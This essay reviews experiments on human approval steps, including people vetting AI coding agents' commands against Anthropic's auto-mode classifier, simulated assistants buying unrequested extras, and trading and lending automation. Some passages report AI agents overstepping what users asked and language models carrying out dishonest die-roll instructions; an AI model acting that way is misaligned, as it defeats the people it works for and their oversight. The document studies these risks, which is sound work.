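A firm can copy this arrangement by having a second clerk type the account number and amount from the invoice without seeing the first clerk's entry, then using software to compare the two. This takes more work than glancing at a completed form, but it gives the second clerk a reason to read the invoice. It does not protect against a false invoice.

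The first checker's reliability also matters. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek summarises, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reader, but not when they followed a less reliable one. People may therefore check least well after very accurate software.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, studied people who checked work after a machine had checked it first. Reynolds (2023), in *Robotic helpers leave humans switched off*, reports that 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot had marked the defects it found. Those working alone found about four in five defects, compared with about three in five for those following the robot. Both groups spent about as long on the task, looked at about as much of each board, and said they had tried hard. A bank could therefore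 miss a difference like this if it tracked how long its staff spent on each approval.

Individual feedback succeeded in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, but Caruso and colleagues also found that feedback raises people's threshold for reporting rare targets even further. The different kinds of feedback may explain the different results. People monitoring the plant expected an assessment of their work after the experiment, which gave them a reason to make an effort. In the search experiments, people got a message after every answer, which mostly confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A firm that wants attentive checkers should probably show each of them, about once a month, the errors they let through, and avoid congratulating them on every correct approval.

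### Checkers who can change the answer

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested people who could overrule a machine. They had 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit each estimate unchanged. The other could adjust it first, and earned more the closer the final answer was to the truth.

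People in the first group chose the model 66% of the time. The option to adjust its predictions raised that share by 7 percentage points, so human oversight made the automated advice more popular. It also made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points when people could adjust them and 17.4 when they couldn't. But people who could adjust them were more confident in their answers.

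These people changed 63% of the estimates, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they changed the bad estimates, those off by 26 points or more, slightly less often than the better ones (60% compared with 64%). They also moved the bad estimates less, by 9.6 points instead of 11.3.

The overall loss in accuracy was only about 3%. People failed to find the large errors because they had the same nine facts about each student as the model, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. They had no way to identify the students whose results would be unusual. The experiment is therefore a fair warning about bad judgement, such as a doubtful loan or an oversized trade, where the checker sees the same file as the software and has no better way to interpret it. It is much less relevant to wrong entries, because a clerk may be able to compare a payment with an invoice, and an extra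 zero is easier to notice than a student whose results will be unusual.

Wrong advice can also mislead a checker who might have judged correctly without it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in simulated cases, with advice from a supposed AI system either before or after they gave their own verdict. Incorrect advice swayed their judgement. Checkers who record their own view before seeing the machine's output at least leave evidence of what they thought without it, but this is hard to arrange for an approval step because the transaction they are checking is itself the machine's output.

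An approval step could therefore have caught very few errors before the firm removed it. This is most likely if errors were rare, the approver had other work to do, an earlier checker or a reliable program had already passed the transaction, and the approver had nothing to compare it with. Many approval steps meet most of these conditions. However, the weak checkers in these experiments still found a good share of the faults, and catching a quarter or half of the errors can save a lot of money when each one is expensive.

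### Taking over when the machine stops

Even a check that catches few errors may keep people familiar with the work, which matters when the software fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested whether people's performance correlated with how much of a job was automated. It ranked systems by how far they went through four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

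When the automation worked normally, more of it generally meant better results, with an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments. Nine experiments also tested people who had to do the job by hand after the automation failed completely. People who had relied on more automation tended to cope worse in these tests, with a correlation of −0.34. More automation also went with a poorer grasp of what the system was doing, but the results varied and were the opposite in two experiments.

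The trade-off was sharpest where software went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. Few of the six tested people after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. The method also recorded only whether each difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a bank can't use it to estimate how many more minutes or mistakes to expect.

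Most of the loss behind the −0.90 probably occurs before a firm removes the approval step, when software starts filling in the supplier, the amount and the date and leaves a person to say yes or no. At that point the software already chooses the action and the approver no longer practises preparing payments, so removing the approval changes less than the earlier step did. If a firm wants staff who can process payments by hand in an emergency, having them prepare some by hand every week is likely to work better than keeping them as approvers. None of the 18 experiments gave people practice with a failure beforehand, so they don't show how much a regular drill would help.

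Researchers disagree about how far any of this applies outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to another researcher, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. Millions of people now supervise a machine in their cars, but Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier findings there as mixed too. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, and results conflicted on whether it changed their mental workload.

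Three of the 18 experiments used experts, such as pilots, in realistic simulations, and the trade-off looked much the same for them as for students. But a complete breakdown is the easiest kind of failure to recognise. Staff at a trading firm may have to work out that a program is sending wrong orders while it still appears to be running normally, and the firm loses money until they do.

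## Experiments on approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command, send a message or spend money. In these approval steps, the checker is usually the person who gave the agent the task. Several researchers have planted bad requests among ordinary ones and counted how many people stopped them. Most of these experiments used programming or office tasks, and only a few involved money.

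### A dangerous command among routine ones

The AI company Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs computer programs. Claude Code used to ask users for approval before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on several plans to "auto mode", in which a classifier (a second AI model) reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people.

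A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. None of these commands ran. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6%), while a classifier stopped 937 (89%).

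The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed, about 5% of the 116 it missed. Having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

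Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because agents that don't stop for approval are more useful to its customers. The bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own code, so a command that wiped the test environment would do them no harm. Programmers whose own work was at risk might have read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also reported the testers' catch rate but not how often they blocked safe commands.

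The classifier's record on real work is slightly weaker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article, reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had asked for. Some of those 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some of these cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A payment classifier could similarly mistake "settle up with our suppliers" for permission to pay a disputed invoice.

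### What users do in real sessions

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect checker would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, so they evidently read some requests closely. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of decision. Plans also come up less often, are written in ordinary language, and arrive when the user is already thinking about the task.

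Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. Flagging could also distort the comparison. Suppose the safety system flagged 10 per 1,000 manual sessions and 30 per 1,000 automatic ones, perhaps because it also flagged attempts the classifier had blocked. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 automatic ones, which reverses the ranking. The actual figures are compatible with auto mode being safer, but they are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

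### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer more approval requests. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 programmers who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to publicly available software. Between the first and second halves of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first.

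Reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient, because approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months. But the AI agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues treat the drop in comments as a sign of less careful reading, but better code would also draw fewer comments. As in Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer checks less when the work contains fewer errors. Without a count of the faults reviewers missed, nobody can tell how much of the change was due to fatigue.

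The clearer sign of fatigue is that people switch the prompts off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Users had let actions through automatically in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear what the command would do.

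For many users, the realistic alternative to automatic review is no review. Anthropic recommended its own classifier over skipping permissions altogether but called it "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Some software turns repeated approvals into a standing permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against this because someone who clicks "yes" 20 times may be tired of the question rather than in favour of the action. Experienced users don't necessarily stop paying attention, though. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. Interrupting the agent can work during a long programming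 task, but it can't recall a payment that has already settled.

### Eighteen everyday actions

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 Americans who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, such as sending a dinner reply and booking a $35 ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy travel insurance and a lounge pass, and to read the user's bank transactions.

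One group approved or denied every action. A second group had an automatic reviewer that let some actions through and sent the rest to the person. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
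| Requests each person answered | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Overstepping actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested purchases approved when asked | 34% | 44% | 61% |

After adjustment, the share of overstepping actions stopped was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

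The share of overstepping actions stopped did not differ reliably between approving every action and automatic review. Yan didn't compare the two directly, but the published intervals imply that approving every action stopped about 6 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from roughly 6 points fewer to 17 points more. The automatic reviewer never refused an action and sent all seven overstepping ones to the person, so people made the final decision on each of them in both groups. The experiment therefore tests whether people judge better when software removes some harmless requests from the queue, and it found no sign that they do. It can't show how well software would do if it decided alone, which Anthropic measured.

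The standing rules failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. People had approved 133 of the 148 overstepping actions that went ahead in this group. Yan couldn't establish why these people approved more than the other groups did. They may have felt they had already set their limits, but that is a guess. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

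### Why one group stopped 60% and the other 14%

People in Yan's first group stopped bad actions more than four times as often as Anthropic's testers did. Bad actions made up 39% of the requests that Yan's group reviewed, while each tester saw one planted command in a whole session. The laboratory experiments on visual search found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so some of this gap is to be expected.

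scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's programming commands against the clock. The commands included many threats (about 34%), and the average player caught two-thirds of them. That is close to Yan's result and far from Anthropic's, so the subject of programming alone can't explain the testers' poor performance. However, the players knew that the point of the game was to find threats.

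Session length may explain some of the gap between Yan's results and Anthropic's, since Yan's participants finished in about 11 minutes, before fatigue had much time to build up. But Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session, so most of the gap was there from the start.

Participants in the two experiments also had different tasks. Yan first asked them whether an assistant should buy an optional extra or read private messages unasked, which came close to describing the bad actions in advance, and then told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had coding work to do, and the prompts interrupted it. Competing tasks also made people worse at catching failures in the flight-simulator experiments.

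The wording of the requests also mattered. Yan's participants read requests such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", which anyone can compare with what they asked for, whereas a programmer has to work out what a command will do. In the browser game, players approved one familiar-looking command 65% of the time, even though the log just above it showed that the command would send data to an outside server.

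*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what information people saw before approving an AI agent's requests, and kept the share of bad requests at half. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about the agent's email, document and purchasing work. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. With a display that stated the combined effect of those steps, the rate was 24%, but there were only 20 people per group, so the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

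The extra information also slowed people down, from a median of 16 seconds per decision with the short description to 33 with the fullest display, and raised the share of legitimate requests they rejected from 8% to 14%. Still, the result shows that people can miss a poorly described bad action even when they have strong reason to expect one.

Finally, some of the actions that Yan counted as bad were hardly bad, whereas nobody would have wanted the commands that Anthropic planted to run on a real system. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because many of them would have wanted that call. The group stopped 68% of the other bad actions.

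Rarity and divided attention probably account for most of the gap, and unclear wording for some of the rest. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time while keeping the kind of request the same, so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Requests to move money

People who approve company payments face conditions closer to those of Anthropic's testers. Nearly every request is correct, and many approvers have other work. But they have more at stake than the testers, and they can sometimes check the payment against an invoice.

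People don't always check the account number on a transfer before approving it, even when they have the correct number to compare it with. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization in Online Bank Security Systems*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues studied customers who had to confirm each transfer with a code from a text message. The message also gave the destination account, which the researchers sometimes altered. According to Finextra's *SMS banking passwords fail to stop hackers*, transfers to the wrong account went through in 21% of cases when at least five digits had changed, and in 61% when only one had.

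People were better at noticing errors while entering the details themselves. In a small test of *IntegriScreen* (2020), a tool that monitors a user's screen, participants filled in online banking forms while the test system altered some of the entries. They noticed 51 of the 56 changes. The tool pointed out some of these, and the participants had just typed the correct details, so an approver looking at a finished payment would probably notice fewer.

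The closest test of how approval requests are worded comes from cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet owners have to sign each transaction, often after seeing little more than raw data. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) compared this display with one that added a plain-language explanation and a coloured risk label. The participants were experienced crypto users, and the requests were simulated.

| Request | Signed with raw data | Signed with explanation and label |
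|---|---|---|
| Let another party spend an unlimited amount | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Fraudulent request | 32.7% | 17.7% |
| Log in to a marketplace | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | 57.7% | 92.2% |

The explanations made people reject more of the dangerous requests and fewer of the harmless ones, so people were not just more cautious overall. But the label already told them which requests were risky, and if it had been wrong, they might have done worse than people with raw data. The paper reports 128 participants, but its percentages fit a sample of about 103, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

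None of these studies planted a few wrong payments in a long queue of correct ones prepared by an AI agent. This matters for the example firm, which has ten wrong payments among 10,000 a day. Yan's participants stopped about 60% of bad actions, but those who had to review every action also failed to let through about 6% of the actions the user had asked for. At those rates, the firm would prevent $30,000 of losses a day but spend about $59,000 on false rejections, before paying anyone to check. Real clerks would probably not stay as suspicious as Yan's participants.

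A clerk who caught 13.6% of errors would perform almost exactly like the weak checker in the earlier calculation, who cost the firm about $18,000 a day. A classifier that caught 89% of errors and blocked 0.4% of correct payments would save about $40,000 a day before its running costs. A person who then caught 5% of the errors the classifier missed would save less than $300 more a day, while checking every payment would cost $20,000.

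These last figures come from dangerous computer commands, which often look dangerous. A payment to the wrong account can look identical to a correct one, so a payment classifier would need supplier records or invoices to perform as well. The earlier exception for rare $50 million errors still applies.

A firm that keeps people in the process has reason to ask for their approval less often and show them more each time. For example, someone could approve the list of suppliers and the total before an agent prepares a batch of payments, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to clicking through 200 prompts. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of such checks with 48 people who supervised simulated agents. In a shopping-cart task, a few checks along the way cut the time to a correct result by 17% compared with one check at the end. Across all the tasks,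 checking along the way saved the most time when the agent went wrong early, and took slightly longer than a single final check when the error came late. The experiment measured time, not missed errors, and every mistake could be undone.

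## Market and delegation experiments on risk-taking

The experiments described so far counted the bad transactions that a checker stopped or missed. But people may also choose different transactions when a system will carry them out without asking again. Discussions of automation often confuse three ways in which removing approval steps could add risk. People may give riskier instructions, the machine may carry out instructions that an employee would have refused, or market prices may become less stable because of the way many programs interact. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a cautious trader with a cautious trading program can still lose money in a market that other people's programs have made unstable.

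In the market experiments, people traded on their own account without needing anyone else's approval, so automation removed only the trader's own decision on each trade.

### Trading robots in a market prone to bubbles

*Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) used a type of experimental market in which traders usually push the price far above the asset's value before it collapses. Groups of eight or nine Australian students, 137 in all, traded a single stock for 15 periods. Each share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents in play money after each period and was worthless after the last one, so anyone could work out that it was worth $7.50 at the start and 50 cents less each period.

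Some groups traded only by hand. Others could also launch simple robots, which bought or sold at a price the student had set in advance. In one version, students could halt or replace a robot at any time. In another, a robot ran until the end of the period. The third version was the same as the second, except that students paid a penalty if they did not launch a robot in time. In all three, students could trade by hand alongside their robots.

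The researchers expected robots to improve prices, especially when students could not halt them, because someone who has to commit to a price in advance should think harder about what the share is worth. In the table, the pricing error is the average distance between the price and the share's value, in either direction.

| | By hand only | Robots, halt at will | Robots, no halting | Compulsory robots, no halting |
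|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Pricing error (cents) | 179 | 172 | 209 | 161 |
| Robots launched per period | – | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Trades per period | 33.7 | 29.5 | 20.3 | 44.7 |

None of the differences in pricing error is statistically significant. In every version, the price passed the share's value around period 5, peaked around period 10 and then fell. When overpricing and underpricing are allowed to cancel out, the average error was 57 cents with robots that students could choose but not halt, compared with 117 cents when they traded by hand. But the average was lower mostly because shares were too cheap in the early periods, which is also a pricing error.

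With so few sessions, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect. For robots that students could halt, the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a 43-cent improvement to a 29-cent deterioration. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the 15 periods of a session as separate markets. In addition, all the manual sessions took place in 2017, while most of the robot sessions were run in 2022 and 2023 with newer software.

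When using robots was voluntary, students were more careful with ones they could not halt, launching fewer than half as many as students who could halt theirs and trading less, but prices were no better. Students who could halt their robots did so about nine times per period for every 11 launches, and this didn't prevent bubbles either. A kill switch's usefulness depends on its user's judgement, and these students apparently misjudged the price with or without robots.

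Up to about period 10, robot sessions had a wider spread (the gap between the best price a buyer offers and the best price a seller will accept), which makes trading more expensive. They also had many flash crashes and surges in the first period. Asparouhova and colleagues defined these as price changes more than two standard deviations from the session's average. In one session, the price swung as students kept stopping and replacing robots. They launched 35 in the first period, although only five were running at any one time.

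In the formal test, however, only compulsory robots led to significantly more flash crashes and surges than manual trading. A likely reason is that students had to pick a robot quickly to avoid the penalty. But the three sessions with compulsory robots also had a third more trades per period than the manual ones, so they had more price changes that could count as extreme.

The odds that a trade was part of a flash crash were about 65% lower when it involved a manual order. Trading by hand may have steadied falling prices, but students chose when to do it, so they may have avoided it when prices were collapsing. Manual orders made no overall difference to the odds of a surge, though small ones that accepted an existing offer roughly doubled those odds.

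Students who used robots did not earn more on average. Those who did best launched several robots and still did much of their trading by hand. Among students who placed similar numbers of orders, each extra launch went with about $1.78 more in final earnings, while a 50-point increase in the percentage of trades left to robots went with about $72 less. Average earnings were $248 in play money. (The paper gives both effects in cents, but earnings varied so much that the analysis could not have detected effects that small, so the unit must be dollars.)

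The researchers had predicted that students who mixed robot and manual trading would earn more, because choosing a robot makes people plan and trading by hand lets them react when the plan fails. They also acknowledge that people who are good at choosing robots may just be good traders. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since students decided for themselves how much to mix. Mixing also couldn't have raised everyone's earnings, because the dividends fixed each group's total.

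### Expecting to meet a robot

Farjam and Kirchkamp (2015), in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets*, tested whether people trade differently when they merely think a trading program could be present. They ran the same kind of market in Germany with 24 groups of six men. They told half of the groups that every trader was human and the other half that a trading program might be taking part. All the traders in these groups were actually human. Prices stayed closer to the share's value in the groups that thought a program might be present, and Farjam and Kirchkamp put the odds that this expectation reduced bubbles at 20,000 to 1.

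Those odds probably overstate the certainty. The statistical model lets the average price vary between groups but not the size of the bubble, so a few groups with unusually small bubbles could account for much of the result.

Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, found no significant effect from a similar announcement in eight sessions with it and eight without. On a scale where 0 means that prices match the shares' value, average mispricing was 0.319 with the announcement and 0.428 without it. The difference of a quarter is in the same direction as the German result, but 16 sessions were too few to distinguish it from chance (p = 0.208).

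The two experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. They also differed in what they told people about the program. Farjam and Kirchkamp showed everyone a word cloud of what earlier students expected a trading program to do and said the program followed it, whereas Angerer and colleagues revealed nothing about its strategy. People may trade more carefully against a program they believe to be rational. In the Australian experiment, students in the robot sessions knew they might be trading with robots, but the bubbles in those sessions were no smaller. If expecting robots does make people more careful, the presence of real robots can evidently cancel out the benefit.

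### Fast programs and slow ones

In their main experiment, Angerer and colleagues put an actual program into the market. People traded two shares, A and B, and B always paid 24 units more per period than A. The price of B should therefore exceed the price of A by 24 units for each period left. Human traders often let prices drift from this gap, and the program made a riskless profit by buying whichever share was too cheap and selling the other.

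One version of the program traded as soon as an opportunity appeared. A second, slower version waited until people had taken four more actions in the market, and traded only if the opportunity was still there. A third version posted its own offers for people to accept. There were eight sessions with each version and 16 without a program.

| | No program | Slow | Fast | Posts offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
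| Error in the gap between A and B | 0.320 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.095 |
| Mispricing of A | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.386 | 0.341 |
| Mispricing of B | 0.382 | 0.251 | 0.289 | 0.217 |
| Program's profit per market | – | 329 | 993 | 1,220 |

All three versions brought the two prices closer to the correct gap. Only the version that posted offers brought prices significantly closer to what the shares were worth, and the evidence for this was clear only for B. That version also made price jumps within a period smaller.

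The program's profit came out of the human traders' earnings. Even the most profitable version took less than 30% of the value of one trader's starting holdings, and eight or nine people shared that loss.

The slow version corrected the gap as well as the fast one, and people lost a third as much money to it. Waiting for an approval would delay a trade similarly, and in this market the delay did not measurably harm prices. But each market had only one program, and a firm whose competitors trade instantly would lose most of these opportunities while it waited.

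No one supervised these programs' individual trades, and all of the programs brought the two prices closer to the correct gap. The Australian students' robots did not make prices more accurate, and the compulsory ones led to more flash crashes and surges. The obvious difference is that Angerer's programs followed a strategy that could not lose money, while the students set their robots' prices according to their own guesses about where the market was going. Whether automation makes a market riskier seems to depend heavily on the instructions people give their programs.

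### Copying another trader

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro, a user picks another trader, and the platform then copies that person's trades with the user's money, without the user approving any of them.

Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) reproduced this in *Copy Trading* with 176 students in Heidelberg. In each of two rounds, every student chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The riskiest asset had a 4% chance of crashing in each of 40 periods, so a student who planned to hold it to the end had about an 80% chance of a crash.

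Before the second round, some students saw a list of 80 other participants, ranked by first-round profits. Others saw the same list with a "copy" button next to each entry. Students who pressed the button received whatever that participant earned in the second round, without knowing what the participant would choose.

| | No list | List | List and copy button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80 | 48 | 48 |
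| Chose the riskiest asset, or copied someone who had | 32.5% | 47.9% | 65% |

Much of the increase came from the list alone. A ranking by past profit tends to put people who took big risks and got lucky at the top, and students followed their example even when they had to make every decision themselves. The increase was 17 percentage points larger with the copy button, but with 48 students in each group, a simple calculation gives a 95% interval for this difference from a decrease of about 3 points to an increase of 36. The experiment is good evidence that rankings encourage risk-taking, but only suggestive evidence that automatic copying adds to it.

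Seventeen students pressed the button, and 12 of them copied the top earner. Students who had chosen cautiously in an earlier lottery test were more likely to copy. They may have thought following a successful trader was the safe option.

The 65% figure counts copiers by what the person they copied had chosen in the first round. The top earner switched to a much safer asset in the second round, so 12 copiers took far less risk than they had apparently intended. At most 21 of the 48 students with a copy button (44%) ended up with the riskiest asset, slightly fewer than among those who saw only the list. The students with a copy button also earned the most on average, largely because of that switch. But the copiers had given up control over how much risk they took, and the top earner could just as easily have moved from a safe asset to a risky one.

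### Selling automatically at a loss

Removing a decision can also make people behave more sensibly. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it, which economists call the disposition effect. One measure of it is the proportion of available gains that an investor cashes in minus the proportion of available losses. Someone who always sells winners and never sells losers scores 1, and someone who treats both alike scores 0.

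In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2016) had 72 people trade six assets whose prices rose by 6% or fell by 5% each round. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, which the participants did not know. A falling price was therefore a sign of a bad asset and a good reason to sell.

One group made every sale by hand. Another set an upper and a lower price limit for each asset when buying it, and the computer sold the whole holding when the price reached either limit. The third group also set limits, but the computer only reminded them of their plan and left the decision to them.

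The disposition effect was significantly smaller with automatic selling, because people sold more of their losing assets while selling winners about as often as before. The reminder made no significant difference, even though people in that group had planned their sales in the same way and got a message at the same moment. The improvement therefore came from the sale going ahead without a further decision, rather than from the planning or the message. People could have bought the asset back at once for the same price, but they didn't.

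The reminder works much like a soft warning, and the person who found it painful to take a loss could ignore it. When a plan is better than people's judgement under pressure, an approval step like this gives them a chance to abandon it. But automatic orders would carry out a bad plan too. The experiment also favoured automatic orders, since every sale went through at the current price. In a real crash, a stop-loss order may sell for much less than its limit.

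The disposition effect concerns which assets people sell, so this result doesn't test risk compensation's prediction that traders with an automatic loss limit will take bigger positions. It also doesn't show that every automatic order helps. Fischbacher and colleagues cite a study of Finnish investors in which those who used automatic orders to sell at a gain had a larger disposition effect than those who sold at the market price. However, the investors chose which orders to use, and the less sophisticated ones used automatic orders more.

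### Cheating through a machine

People may also ask a machine to do something they would not do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants could earn more if die rolls were reported dishonestly. According to a summary in Disabled World, 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they delegated the reporting by setting a general goal for the machine.

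People sought much more cheating from the machine when they could set a broad goal or choose the examples it learned from, rather than ask for cheating explicitly. This happened whether people chose to delegate or had to, so it wasn't just that dishonest people were more willing to use the machine.

Trading instructions differ in the same way. "Buy 100 shares at no more than $50" leaves much less room for misconduct that the client hasn't asked for than "get me the best return you can." If vagueness is what makes cheating easier, an approval step that shows the exact transaction might make it harder, because the person would have to see the dishonest act and agree to it. This is a guess, and an approver who profits from the cheating might well agree.

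Other experiments in the series had people write instructions in ordinary language, for either a language model or another person. People did not consistently request more cheating from the model than from a person. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task made the models less likely to comply but usually did not eliminate the problem. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

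In this case the extra risk comes from the machine's compliance, and it can arise even if the people in charge are no less honest than before. An employee who refuses to prepare a false report or a prohibited trade acts as an informal approval step. A firm that replaces the employee with an AI agent can lose that check even if it keeps every formal approval step.

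## Field comparisons of lending and stock trading with and without people

Studies of real loans, trades and payments avoid the main weakness of laboratory experiments because the people involved have jobs and money at stake. But lenders record defaults and exchanges record prices, rather than counting errors. In most of these studies, software or a rule change also replaced people who made decisions rather than people who approved others' work.

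### Car loans decided by people or by software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large US company that finances car purchases, mostly for people with poor credit. A car dealer sends the buyer's application to several lenders at once. At each lender, an underwriter (an employee who judges loan risk) rejects the application or offers terms, and the dealer picks the best offer.

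In 2013 the company began randomly assigning each application, with equal odds, to an underwriter or to a program that made the whole decision. About two million applications were assigned this way, and they led to about 140,000 loans. Because assignment was random, the program should not have received easier cases than the underwriters.

| | Underwriters | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
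| Loans that defaulted | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Average interest rate | about 18.7% | about 19.1% |

The software's loans were 10.2% more profitable in relative terms and defaulted 6.8% less often, or about 16 fewer defaults per 1,000 loans. Loans with higher interest rates usually default more, because lenders charge riskier borrowers more and the payments are harder to keep up. The software charged higher rates and still had fewer defaults, so it must have been better at matching rates to risk.

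This company expects more than a fifth of its borrowers to default and sets its interest rates to cover the loss, so a single default or repayment doesn't show whether the lending decision was good. The experiment therefore measures average judgement over thousands of loans. It can't show whether underwriters or software more often entered the wrong amount.

Many of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so part of the profit is an estimate. Estimating doesn't seem to have changed the result much. Jansen and colleagues found that the software's advantage was 2.5 percentage points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, compared with 2.7 for all loans.

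The missing applications are a bigger gap. Indarte (2021), who discussed the paper at a conference, pointed out that the data include only loans the company made, so nobody can confirm that the lottery gave people and software similar applicants. She also asked how the company ran the lottery. However, the software made about as many loans as the underwriters, so its higher profit per loan did not come from rejecting most applicants. The experiment also took place entirely while the US economy was growing. A program trained on past borrowers might do worse in a recession, when an underwriter could notice that a local factory had closed.

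### Why the underwriters did worse

According to Jansen and colleagues, the company's underwriters used guidelines to sort borrowers into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate. The company's software put the same risk factors into an equation, which could give every borrower a slightly different rate.

The riskiest borrower in a tier gets the same rate as the safest, so a lender in an auction tends to make the best offer, and win the loan, when it has charged too little. Some of the underwriters' disadvantage may therefore come from the guidelines rather than their own judgement. Underwriters who could see the equation's result might have done better, but the experiment did not include such a group.

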